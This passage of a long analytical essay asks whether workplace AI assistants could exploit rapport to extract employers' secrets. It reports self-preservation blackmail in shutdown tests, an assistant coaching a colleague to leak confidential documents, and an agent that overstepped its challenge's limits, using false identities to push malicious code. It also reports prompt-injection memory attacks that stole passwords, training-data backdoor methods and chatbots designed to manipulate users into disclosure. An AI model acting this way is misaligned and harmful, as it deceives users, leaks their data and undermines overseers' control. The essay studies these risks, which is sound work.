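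At work, convenience may be a more common reason for disclosure than sympathy. In a September 2026 survey of 209 security professionals by O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher, more than half said co-workers at least occasionally put sensitive data into AI tools that their employer had not approved (Markovic, 2026, *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*). Where the employer had a comprehensive AI policy, 17 percent of respondents called this widespread, compared with 35 percent where the policy was only basic. Mike Loukides of O'Reilly argued that people without guidance use whatever gets the job done. The respondents were describing their colleagues, who might have answered differently.

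People also seem to tell chatbots more personal things over repeated sessions, according to earlier research summarised in *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026). Heavier use was associated with loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, though lonely people may simply use chatbots more. Kwok and colleagues note that length, topic and intimacy tend to change together in real conversations, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one.

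In their own experiments with simulated users, language models responded differently to equally intimate messages depending on how much the user had confided earlier. The clearest difference was whether a model accepted or challenged the user's view. Confiding in an assistant can therefore change how it later treats the user, even when nobody has tampered with the assistant.

A month of casual chat can also reveal much of what a case officer tries to learn when assessing a possible source. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied 20 people who had texted an AI companion for a month, sending about 159 messages each on average. Subjects such as work-life balance, substance use and personal fears came up without explicit probing. An AI system then used the conversations to predict each person's answers to a 57-item values questionnaire. Its predictions agreed moderately well with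 the participants' own answers, although it overestimated how much they valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition.

Thirteen of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values after a two-hour interview in which they examined the system's conclusions about them. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses the appearance of understanding to deceive people, but they did not test whether anyone could exploit their participants this way.

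Hardly any of this research concerns workplace assistants. The participants mostly talked about their own lives, and the O'Reilly survey covered what employees paste into AI tools, not how they feel about those tools.

### The trial with 502 people

Zhan and colleagues built 12 chatbots by combining three language models with four sets of instructions. The ordinary chatbot had only default instructions to converse. The direct chatbot openly asked for personal information. The benefit-first chatbot was told to help with the user's request before asking. The empathetic chatbot was also told to help and ask, but it added emotional support, stories about other people's similar experiences and assurances of confidentiality. This resembles the way Burkett describes case officers using reciprocation, with sympathy as the favour.

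The researchers paid volunteers $4 for about 20 minutes and told them only that the study was about their experience of using a chatbot. Participants could choose their own topics. Six hundred people finished, and the researchers excluded 98 who had failed attention checks, barely used the chatbot or given the same answer to every question. That left 40 to 45 people per chatbot. Software then counted the personal details in every conversation, using 103 categories that ranged from names to credit card numbers. Its results agreed well with those of a researcher who coded 60 conversations by hand.

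Each of the three hostile kinds of chatbot had a statistically significant advantage over the ordinary one. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They disclosed sensitive facts such as health conditions and income less often.

Zhan and colleagues found that the direct and benefit-first chatbots both obtained significantly more data than the empathetic one. They had expected the benefit-first version to obtain the most, but it did no better than the direct one. They still call the empathetic approach the most effective, because it obtained more than an ordinary chatbot while arousing much less suspicion than the direct and benefit-first versions.

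Empathetic chatbots also received more honest answers. The researchers randomly sampled 70 people who admitted giving false information and compared their answers with their records at Prolific, the company that supplied the volunteers. They could check 41 cases and confirmed that 40 people had lied. Only four of the 40 had talked to an empathetic chatbot.

| Chatbot | Personal data obtained | Users' trust | Verified liars (of 40) |
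|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Least, mostly close to none | Comparison group | 3 (7.5%) |
| Direct | Most, level with benefit-first | Lower than for ordinary or empathetic | 16 (40%) |
| Benefit-first | Most, level with direct | Lower than for ordinary | 17 (42.5%) |
| Empathetic | More than ordinary, less than direct or benefit-first | Not significantly different from ordinary | 4 (10%) |

The percentages are shares of the 40 participants who lied, so the 10 percent for the empathetic chatbot is not the share of its users who lied. The figure for the ordinary chatbot may be too low, since people who told it almost nothing gave the researchers little to check. But participants' own reports support the difference between the hostile versions. People who used the direct and benefit-first chatbots were significantly more likely to report giving false or incomplete information than people who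 used the empathetic one.

Comparing the empathetic chatbot with the ordinary one does not isolate the effect of rapport, because in about 85 percent of its conversations the ordinary one rarely requested personal data. The empathetic chatbot both asked more and showed sympathy, and asking alone would have produced some extra answers. A fairer comparison is with the benefit-first chatbot, which also helped users before asking for data and asked about as often as the empathetic one. When the researchers added sympathy to that design, users disclosed less data.

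This result may understate the value of what the empathetic chatbot obtained. The count weights every personal detail equally, whether an age or an illness, and includes false answers. People invented some of the extra data they gave the direct and benefit-first chatbots, and the published figures do not show how much of those chatbots' lead would remain without it. Somebody who wanted as many records as possible might still choose the direct version, but a spy who needed accurate information and an unsuspecting source would have good reason to prefer the empathetic one.

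Discomfort may explain why people responded differently. Participants showed it in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbots and a fifth of those with the benefit-first ones. "I felt like I was being interrogated," one wrote. Another wanted advice from a benefit-first chatbot about changing jobs and was annoyed when it asked for a name and age, which had nothing to do with the question.

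No participant reported discomfort with an empathetic chatbot, and one compared it to chatting with a friend on a messaging app. A few found its stories about others inauthentic, and one asked why it needed personal information when it was just an AI. But its questions usually followed from what the user had been talking about, and participants rated them as no less relevant or justified than the ordinary chatbot's, so relevance may have mattered as much as kindness. A workplace assistant has an advantage here because questions about an employee's work are usually relevant to the task.

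Users of the direct and benefit-first versions saw a greater privacy risk, but many kept answering even when they noticed that the chatbot was asking for too much. Some gave a made-up name or named a continent instead of a country. Users of the empathetic version had less reason to take such precautions because the conversation did not feel risky to them.

Zhan and colleagues also compared their chatbots with a form. They offered 50 new participants a more personalised chatbot in return for personal details, and told them this was optional. Twelve people (24 percent) gave some information. Only three completed every field, and all three had entered false information. By contrast, more than 90 percent of people disclosed something to the hostile chatbots.

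That figure comes from the two most productive of the nine hostile chatbots, both of which used the largest model. The benefit-first version got 39 of 40 people to disclose something, and the empathetic version got 40 of 43. The form was also easier to refuse, because it had a button for continuing without giving any data, whereas people talking to a chatbot had to ignore a question or decline to answer it. The comparison is good evidence that people disclose more in conversation than on a form, but not that rapport is the reason, since the benefit-first chatbot did at least as well as the empathetic one.

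The chatbots also obtained details that a form would probably have missed. The most anyone volunteered in the form's open field was a remark about family and reading, whereas one person who asked a chatbot for honeymoon advice explained how the couple had met at 16 and that one of their mothers still opposed the marriage. Stories like this also reveal things about people who have not agreed to it. At work, those people could include colleagues with problems that a spy might exploit.

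King's College London, where most of the researchers work, said in a press release about the trial, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), that malicious chatbots could get people to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information. Zhan and colleagues give no such ratio in the text of their paper, which presents the amounts in a chart and reports which differences are statistically significant. "Up to" implies a comparison between the most successful chatbot and the ordinary one. Most people told the ordinary one almost nothing, so even a few details would produce a large multiple. The number also does not measure the effect of rapport, since the empathetic chatbots did not obtain the most data.

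The choice of model also affected how much users disclosed. The largest, a version of Meta's Llama 3, obtained more information than the two smaller ones. Users complained that it asked too many questions at once, but they did not consider it riskier. The smallest, from the French company Mistral, often stopped following its instructions after a few exchanges and only answered questions. All three are far weaker than the models available in late 2026, which would probably follow such instructions more consistently if their safeguards allowed it.

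### Going after particular facts

A spy usually wants specific information and may have no use for a person's age or hobbies. *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a study from Tsinghua University, tested chatbots that tried to obtain a chosen type of information, such as financial or medical details, while helping with something else. The 84 participants were mostly Chinese university students, with an average age of just under 24. Each had nine conversations, covering study, work and everyday life.

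Even the comparison chatbot had a hidden aim of drawing out information without seeming intrusive. The other versions also used manipulative strategies, and one switched between them depending on how the user responded. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding manipulation to a chatbot that was already covertly seeking information.

The manipulative chatbots obtained at least one item of the type they were after in 61.7 percent of conversations, compared with 20.2 percent for the comparison chatbot. The success rate roughly tripled, which Zhang and colleagues emphasise as a 205.4 percent increase. The adaptive version had the highest average success rate, at 73.3 percent.

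However, when Zhang and colleagues report results for each strategy separately, they give the comparison chatbot a success rate of 32.7 percent instead of 20.2, presumably because they averaged differently. The adaptive version's success rate was slightly more than double the 32.7 percent figure. The six manipulative versions together averaged about 57 percent in these results, roughly three-quarters higher than the comparison chatbot. That is still a large effect, but the published headline figure comes from the comparison that shows a larger one.

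Targeting a specific type of information made the most difference for the details people use to prove their identity. Chatbots obtained these details in 43.7 percent of conversations when they targeted them, and in none when they had no particular target. One participant who wanted help with exam revision gave a phone number to a chatbot that had offered a nonexistent reminder service. People mentioned their habits and lifestyle in most conversations, whatever the chatbot was trying to find out.

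Conversations about study yielded the most targeted information, averaging 0.89 items each, compared with 0.76 for work and 0.54 for everyday life. Zhang and colleagues suggest that study and work offer more natural ways to bring up subjects such as money or achievements. If so, an assistant may not need to make a work conversation personal before asking useful questions.

The trial is weaker evidence about warmth than its summary suggests. Zhang and colleagues write that users rated the manipulative chatbots as more empathetic and trustworthy, but none of their rating scales measured empathy. The empathy claim rests on written comments, in which some participants called the chatbots warm, patient or polite. The adaptive version scored significantly higher on trust than the comparison chatbot when it sought information in general, but not when it sought a particular type of information.

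An assistant may be able to get people to confide in it mainly by being good at its job. The adaptive version was the most successful chatbot in the trial, but it was not especially warm. Comments on it mostly praised its competence, and some people found its tone impersonal. Participants often assumed that it needed the information to help them better. Friendliness had some effect, since one participant admitted finding it hard to refuse a chatbot that seemed so enthusiastic. The people Cao and colleagues interviewed also opened up to chatbots that seemed to understand and help them, even though they did not believe the chatbots cared.

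Zhang and colleagues conclude that users failed to detect the manipulation. They infer this from good ratings and from comments in which users treated the questions as part of the service. Many participants complained that some chatbots wandered off the subject. This may have been a sign of the hidden aim, but participants apparently took it for poor performance.

To protect participants' anonymity, the researchers did not check whether the answers were true. Participants said afterwards that they had given genuine information, but given the lies in the King's College London trial, some may not have. Zhang and colleagues report that the method worked about equally well with three different models. Those models chose the strategies, but OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the replies in every case, so the result does not show that a small model could do both.

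### A week with a hidden AI partner

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) let relationships develop over a week rather than an hour. They asked volunteers, who believed the study was about how people form relationships online, to text two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI system, but the 22 volunteers who finished thought both were human.

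Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on the methods of romance fraudsters, although the conversations remained platonic. At the end, participants reported more emotional trust in the AI partner and felt more connected to it. One described its company as "almost addictive". Participants also rated it somewhat higher for reliability, but not to a statistically significant degree. They sent the AI partner between 70 and 80 percent of all their messages.

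On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. Forty-six percent (about ten people) did so for the AI partner and 18 percent (about four) for the human. But the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, so some of the difference may reflect which app people wanted. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who did this as part of their ordinary duties, and an experienced fraudster might have compared better with the AI. Still, some participants trusted the AI enough to install an app at its request, which is closer to granting access than anything the other two trials measured.

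Some participants became suspicious, usually because their partner knew so much, but nearly all of them accepted an innocent explanation. When the AI system forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, it apologised for being forgetful and the conversation went on. After the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. One participant said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Gressel and colleagues attribute the correct identifications to hindsight, since the oddities made sense once people knew what to look for. The choice may also have been easy because participants knew that one of the two partners was a machine.

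Asking the system whether it was an AI would not have helped. Gressel and colleagues tested the same kind of disguise on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using questions an ordinary user might ask, and none disclosed that it was an AI. Employees do not face this deception, because they know their workplace assistant is a program. But they might not notice whom it is working for, and the trial did not test that.

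It also leaves open whether people would have trusted the AI partner as much if they had known it was an AI. The interviews by Cao and colleagues suggest that people can still confide in a chatbot when they know what it is, but none of the interviewees had been the target of a week-long campaign. A trial that told only some participants about the AI could separate the effect of its conversation from the effect of hiding that it was an AI.

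Criminals have begun to use AI for this kind of work, though mostly to assist human staff. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around romance-fraud operations, most of them low-level scammers whom traffickers had forced into the job. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff spent their time finding victims and building trust by text. All 34 insiders interviewed since late 2024 reported using ChatGPT daily. They used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies.

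The researchers found no operation that had fully automated trust-building. Insiders told them that trafficked workers still cost less than access to the models. Even if that changes, the gangs may keep using people for the final stage. They hand the victim to a senior specialist before trying to extract large sums, because a mistake then could waste weeks of work. Asking someone to commit espionage is a similar step in recruitment, and an assistant that had gained the person's trust could likewise leave it to a human.

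### From personal facts to employers' secrets

Success rates for obtaining hobbies and phone numbers cannot be used to estimate those for obtaining secrets, which are probably lower. People are free to tell a chatbot their age or income and will probably suffer no harm, but an employee who discloses an unreleased design or a classified figure may break a contract or the law, and may have been trained not to do so.

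The volunteers may also have been unusually willing to answer. Zhan and colleagues recruited only people who had completed at least 500 tasks on Prolific, who were presumably used to giving researchers information about themselves. Participants in all three trials knew they were taking part in research and may have trusted the universities to look after their data. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that many participants lied about facts Prolific already had on file, which suggests that they did not feel entirely safe.

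The trials may, however, have been too short to show how a long relationship affects what people disclose. Participants in the King's College London study had a single session, and those in Beijing spent about 50 minutes on the experiment. The WhatsApp trial lasted a week, whereas Mariam Thompson had known her correspondent for two years or more before he asked about informants. If disclosures to chatbots do become more personal over repeated sessions, an assistant that someone uses every working day for a year could learn more than these experiments would predict. It could also space out its questions so that none stood out, whereas the experimental chatbots had only minutes or days to get results.

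Researchers could test whether rapport makes people more likely to reveal an employer's secrets by giving volunteers a fictitious secret and paying them to keep it. Some volunteers would then work with a warm assistant for several weeks and others with a businesslike one, and both assistants would ask the same questions. None of the three trials used this design.

One exchange in the Beijing trial comes close to the case of an employee with something to protect. The participant wanted help organising a team's project files, and the chatbot asked for the login details of the company's internal system. The participant refused because sharing a work password was against company policy, but they had already told the chatbot the system's name and confirmed that it was closed to outside tools.

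## How could a workplace assistant come to act against its user?

The chatbots in those trials pressed people for information because researchers had instructed them to. No sensible employer would knowingly do the same to its own staff, so the trials matter at work only if an assistant can come to act against its user in some other way. An outsider can hijack it, someone can plant a backdoor during its training, a new operator can take over the service, or the model can learn aims that nobody intended. Researchers have demonstrated hijacking on real office products, but the evidence for the other routes comes mostly from one company's bankruptcy, small models and test environments.

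### Hijacking through what the assistant reads

When an employee asks for a summary of a report, the assistant receives the request and the report as a single stretch of text. It should follow instructions only from the request, but language models cannot reliably tell the two apart, which is why prompt injection works. Developers train models to resist prompt injection and filter out patterns they recognise, but no such measure stops it every time, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's account of attacks on Microsoft's Copilot assistants.

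A prompt injection can steal data when an assistant has access to private data, reads text from outsiders, and has some way of sending information out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, meets the first two conditions in normal use because it reads an employee's email, chats and shared files, many of which other people write.

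In 2023 the same researcher showed that Bing Chat, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, could leak data through the way it displayed images. Microsoft fixed the fault, and the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini soon made similar fixes. An attack like that normally lasts only for the conversation in which the assistant reads the planted text, so the instruction is gone once the employee starts a new chat.

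Memory removes this limit. Many assistants now store facts and preferences about a user and consult them in later conversations, which is part of what makes them feel familiar. But an injected instruction can also enter this memory, and Microsoft (2026) warns that the assistant then treats it as one of the user's preferences.

In late 2025, Embrace The Red showed that instructions hidden in a harmless-looking biography of Albert Einstein could turn Microsoft 365 Copilot against its user. When a user asked for a summary, Copilot gave a normal one and asked whether the information had been helpful. Any answer, yes or no, led it to save the hidden instruction. From then on, whenever the user pasted a password into any conversation, Copilot sent it to the researcher's server.

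The leak would have continued until someone found and deleted the memory entry. Microsoft had turned the memory feature on by default, and its documentation still said in April 2026 that audit logs did not record changes to memory. Nobody is known to have used this attack against a real company. The researcher reported the faults to Microsoft, which blocked the memory attack in December 2025 and, in March 2026, finished closing the route by which data escaped.

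Outsiders do try to plant lasting instructions in other people's assistants, but the known attempts were for marketing. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such instructions in links circulating by email. They came from 31 legitimate companies, which had hidden them behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page. The companies wanted assistants to remember them as trusted sources, and their success varied from one assistant to another. A spy could use the same method, but Microsoft did not report anyone using it to collect secrets.

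A hijacked assistant follows instructions from whoever wrote the text that hijacked it. The attacks demonstrated so far have relied very little on the assistant's relationship with the user. The memory planted in Copilot depended on a password turning up and did not make the assistant ask for one. Another flaw in the same product, discovered by the security firm Varonis, let attackers steal emails and authentication codes through specially made web links, according to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). Microsoft has patched it. Neither attack required elicitation, although in principle a stored instruction could direct an assistant to attempt it by steering conversations towards a chosen subject for months.

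### Backdoors planted in training

To plant a backdoor, an attacker must get examples into a model's training data that link a trigger to the behaviour the attacker wants. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that only about 250 poisoned documents could create a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), however much clean text the training data contained.

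*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can strengthen a poison, though developers might expect it to weaken the poison or make no difference. The researchers told a small language model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another's traits from unrelated output like this if both started as the same model. But when the researchers trained a fresh copy of the model on the 5,000 lists, it never answered in German.

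They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The copy now answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Without the clean lists, even 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4 percent of the time.

Clarke and colleagues think the clean data works by providing a contrast. In the poisoned lists, Michael's name always appears together with the number task, so the model has no reason to connect German with the name in particular. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the best explanation. They express this in a simple formula:

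L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

L is the share of the trait that the new model shows when the trigger appears. The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are n_p and n_c, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to connect the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With a set to 50 and c to 1,500, L is about 3 percent for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and about 76 percent when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. Clarke and colleagues chose those values of a and c to illustrate the idea, so the resemblance to the measured results does not confirm it.

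The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on examples of gaming a test, each with an instruction to care only about passing. Under that instruction, 6.7 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3 percent before training. When clean examples made up four-fifths of the data, the rate rose to 15.7 percent under that instruction but was 4.5 percent under an ordinary instruction.

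A developer could therefore test a batch of data separately, find nothing wrong, and still create a backdoor by mixing it with good data. The trigger can also be very selective. One model learned five backdoors at once, each connecting a different name with a different language. A backdoor that affected a single employee would be hard for anyone else in the office to notice.

These results may not carry over to an office assistant acting against its user. Clarke and colleagues used two language models, with about four and eight billion parameters, and only fine-tuned them, which means giving a finished model some further training. They did not test larger models trained in full, or poison added while a model was first learning from large amounts of text. The clean data also had to resemble the poison. When they replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the models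 stopped answering in German. Answering in German is also much simpler than leading a conversation towards a secret over several weeks, and the experiments do not show that a trigger could produce such behaviour.

Clearing an assistant's memory would not remove a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the model itself. It could last as long as the employer used that model, although further training might weaken it. When Clarke and colleagues adjusted all of the smaller model's parameters, the German answers had disappeared by the end of most runs.

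A deliberate backdoor serves whoever poisoned the data, but similar behaviour may arise without anyone planting it. Developers sometimes train one model on the output of several specialised models. Clarke and colleagues suggest that if one of the specialised models had an unwanted trait, the new model might learn to show it only in that model's subject.

### A change of operator

The chatbots in the King's College London trial were hostile because their operator instructed them to be, with no hijacking or backdoor involved. Users generally cannot see such instructions, and an operator can change them at any time. Trusting an assistant therefore also means trusting its operator, who can be replaced while the assistant keeps the same name and manner.

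Someone who breaches the service and copies its stored conversations learns what users have confided. If they can also rewrite the assistant's instructions, they can use it to continue those conversations. A government could coerce the operator into handing over the conversations or control of the instructions, and a buyer of the service can acquire both legally.

A bankruptcy court in Delaware is considering such a sale. Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters as friends, therapists and romantic partners, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. On December 2 it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC the winning bidder for its app, brand and AI models, with a bid of more than $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), user data will move with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chat histories. Accounts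 of users under 18 will not transfer. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8.

Character.AI says it is not selling the data to a data buyer and that the new owner is committed to its privacy and safety standards. But Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the contract the two companies signed in November required a court order letting the chats move without fresh consent. Character.AI's own privacy promises would expire when the sale closed, and the contract did not commit the buyer to any privacy or safety rules after that. The price at that stage was $10 million, and the final terms may differ.

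The buyer was also hard to identify. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Smirks and Pangs was created on November 13, one day before Character.AI chose it to open the bidding. Character.AI tried to keep the buyer's backer secret until a judge insisted on disclosure. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Forty-two state attorneys general tried to block the sale, and they say the data includes sensitive conversations from more than 21 million American accounts.

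Nothing suggests that Octave Advisors wants anyone's secrets. But for more than a week, the public did not know who was trying to buy the private conversations of millions of people, and it found out only because a court was supervising the sale. An intelligence service could also bid for such a company through a new, unfamiliar firm, and in an ordinary private sale there might be no judge to ask who was behind the bid.

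An employer that buys a workplace assistant can negotiate what happens to its data if the supplier changes owners, but an employee who talks about work to a personal app has no such protection. A hostile new owner could exploit the conversations for as long as it ran the service, and even users who left immediately might not be able to get their old messages back.

### Misalignment in simulated offices

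*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares a misaligned assistant to a loyal, productive employee who has learned a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. The misalignment can last until someone retrains or replaces the model, and it may appear only in unusual circumstances. Researchers have therefore invented such circumstances to test how models behave.

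Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known tests of this kind in 2025. The tests placed models from several developers in fictional companies and gave them a reason to misbehave. In one scenario, the model faced shutdown and had compromising information about a person it could threaten. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs. Models also took harmful actions in a corporate espionage scenario.

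The researchers designed these situations to make misconduct tempting, so the 96 percent is not an estimate of how often an assistant would blackmail anyone in a real office. Blackmail, which belongs under compromise in the MICE list, is also very different from winning someone's trust.

No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. Anthropic attributes much of the earlier blackmail to training that was mostly ordinary chat and had not prepared the models to act with tools. It later had more success when it trained them to explain why some actions were better than others. But it also found that training on situations very similar to the test could reduce blackmail without improving behaviour on a broader assessment.

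Some models may also behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested.

Lynch and colleagues also describe a simulation that comes much closer to exploiting trust. Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant to a safety team in a fictional version of Anthropic. Atlas found old test results suggesting that the company was about to exaggerate how well its new model resisted misuse. It raised this with the team and then the leadership, who said they were confident in the result. Atlas accepted their decision. After the launch, the old results disappeared from a shared drive. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message.

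Atlas then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher whom it had earlier helped report a bug. In its private reasoning, it described her as "scared but possibly willing to act". It sent her evidence, told her that researchers elsewhere were relying on the misleading claim, and offered her every document it had if she decided to do something. It thanked her for believing it, said it was not asking her to be a whistleblower, and warned her that she could lose her job. Eventually Jenny asked for help with a post that would look like an innocent technical question. Atlas drafted one, and she posted it in a channel that other companies could read.

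This is more like recruitment than elicitation, because Jenny knew what she was doing. Atlas already had the confidential information but needed her ability to post it. Burkett's principles of liking and commitment fit some of the messages well, although Jenny often started the conversations herself and Atlas's reasoning showed hesitation about involving her. Atlas apparently wanted to correct a misleading safety claim, but an employer could still lose confidential information to an assistant that meant well.

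Another AI system played Jenny and all the other colleagues, so no human gave in to Atlas. Lynch et al. had told that system never to suggest leaking, so the idea came from Opus 4.5. But they had also made an outside channel clearly visible and told Atlas to do the right thing even when it was hard.

Lynch and colleagues give no rate for this kind of coaching because they have no reliable way to count it automatically, but they did count how often models themselves sent confidential information outside the company. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in three of 20 runs, six other models did so in one of 20 each, and another six never did. The researchers had searched for scenarios in which models would misbehave, so these figures cannot be used to estimate the risk in an ordinary office.

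### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, an AI agent put pressure on real people during a cybersecurity challenge run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Agents in the challenge had to attack a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

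In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It had wrongly concluded that this would help it reach its target, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code.

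Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent changed the code to make it look harmless and argued with him. A second false account joined in, posing as a user of the software who had reviewed and approved the change. Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and the two accounts made him begin to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it.

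AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and urges caution in interpreting the incident. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the public could not use the models in this form. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within its intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed. AISI observed only a small number of events and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It also does not know when the agent understood that its actions were affecting the real world.

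AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who read the instructions, argues in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models found loopholes in the rules and did not break them. That may be fair, but it offers employers little reassurance, because few managers would think to tell an assistant not to invent colleagues.

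The agent seems to have been trying to complete its task. Anthropic (2026) reached a similar conclusion about four other incidents, in which Claude models gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found that the models had been reckless and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, but found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise. In a simulation based on one of those incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30 percent of the time.

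A workplace assistant might therefore press an employee for a password just because it needs one to finish a job. It would already have the employee's trust, whereas the false accounts in July were strangers to the maintainer and had to invent reasons for him to trust them. A request connected with an assigned task might also look normal. However, the July agent was trying to get people to accept or run its code, and it had only days to work on them. The incident shows that a model can deceive people without being told to, but not that it would patiently build a friendship to obtain a secret.

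### Known cases

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public account of a workplace assistant using rapport to obtain an employer's secrets. The reported leaks were simpler. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a settings file, searched more widely and exposed working passwords. *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (Human Resources Director, 2026) covers the mathematician Hannah Fry's experiment with an agent called Cass. Both agents gave away information they already had, as the contractor's agent allegedly did on the Pentagon network.

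Such a case could have happened without anyone reporting it, since companies have little reason to disclose one. The July incident came to light because AISI's security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network, and Demir could prove his suspicion by running the code. An assistant that only asked an employee questions about her work would leave no malicious code to test, and its conversations might look like ordinary help.

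## Why would rapport matter if the assistant can already read the files?

An assistant that can open an employee's mail and documents has little need to build rapport with her. If an outsider hijacks it, the assistant can copy a test report and send it out within seconds. Getting the same facts from her in conversation could take weeks, and the results would be less reliable, because people misremember figures, leave things out and sometimes lie. Each question would also give her another chance to wonder why the assistant was asking.

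The reported leaks support this objection, since they all involved data that the assistants could already read. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes how attackers have misused AI, and in most of these operations the AI directly carried out or coordinated the attack. That is only indirect evidence, since a report on cyberattacks would probably miss an assistant that just asked too many questions. But rapport adds almost nothing when an assistant can both read a secret and send it out.

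Even if rapport leads the engineer to tell her assistant a secret, an outsider still has to get it from the assistant. An employer who has blocked every route for files has probably blocked the same routes for conversations. The exception is when a person carries the secret out, as Jenny did for Atlas in the simulated office.

### What the assistant cannot read

Some of what a spy wants isn't in any file an assistant can reach. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, calls this a "critical residual" that only human sources can supply. His examples are foreign leaders' intentions and information on computers with no outside connection. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American nonprofit that studies technology and national security, made a similar argument in *The Digital Case Officer* (2025). It added that people discuss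 the most sensitive government and corporate plans face to face, away from any networked device.

Mulligan expects information that isn't in files to become more valuable as AI improves. If every intelligence service can steal files easily, stolen files give none of them an advantage. He compares this to horse betting, where gamblers with statistical models made fortunes in the 1980s at the expense of those without them. Every serious gambler now has the models, so the advantage increasingly comes from instinct and judgement again. However, employers can also reduce the amount of information that isn't in files, for example by having an assistant transcribe their meetings.

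Both works defend the continued use of human spies, and neither shows that a chatbot could collect what is missing from the files. But every office has some information of this kind, and employees have reasons to share it with an assistant even without any special warmth. An engineer may know which test result her team distrusts, or which two designs failed before the one that worked. She will often explain such things without being asked, because the assistant gives better help when it has the background. She may also reveal her company's intentions by asking for help with an unannounced bid.

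Rapport probably matters most for learning about colleagues' weaknesses. People rarely write down that a co-worker is in debt or feels cheated of a promotion, although a case officer looking for sources would very much like to know. No ordinary task requires an employee to tell the assistant these things, so she is most likely to mention them if she also talks to it about her day.

Many passwords are already in files and messages, where a hijacked assistant can find them. An employee who has memorized a password and not written it down anywhere has probably been trained never to share it, and may refuse to tell even an assistant she likes.

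Reading files does not give the assistant a person's power to approve or carry out an action. The agent in the July 2026 incident could write malicious code, but it needed a maintainer to accept the code. For approvals like this, a person's confidence in the assistant may matter more than affection for it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes deception that exploits personal relationships from deception that exploits the impersonal trust people place in strangers and institutions. Exploiting impersonal trust requires only a brief, convincing performance, not a long friendship. People place this kind of trust in their employer's own assistant from its first day.

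### An engineer and a restricted design store

Suppose the engineer with the cracked turbine blades has an assistant that can read her project notes but not the restricted store where the company keeps its blade drawings. Someone outside the company wants the redesigned blade.

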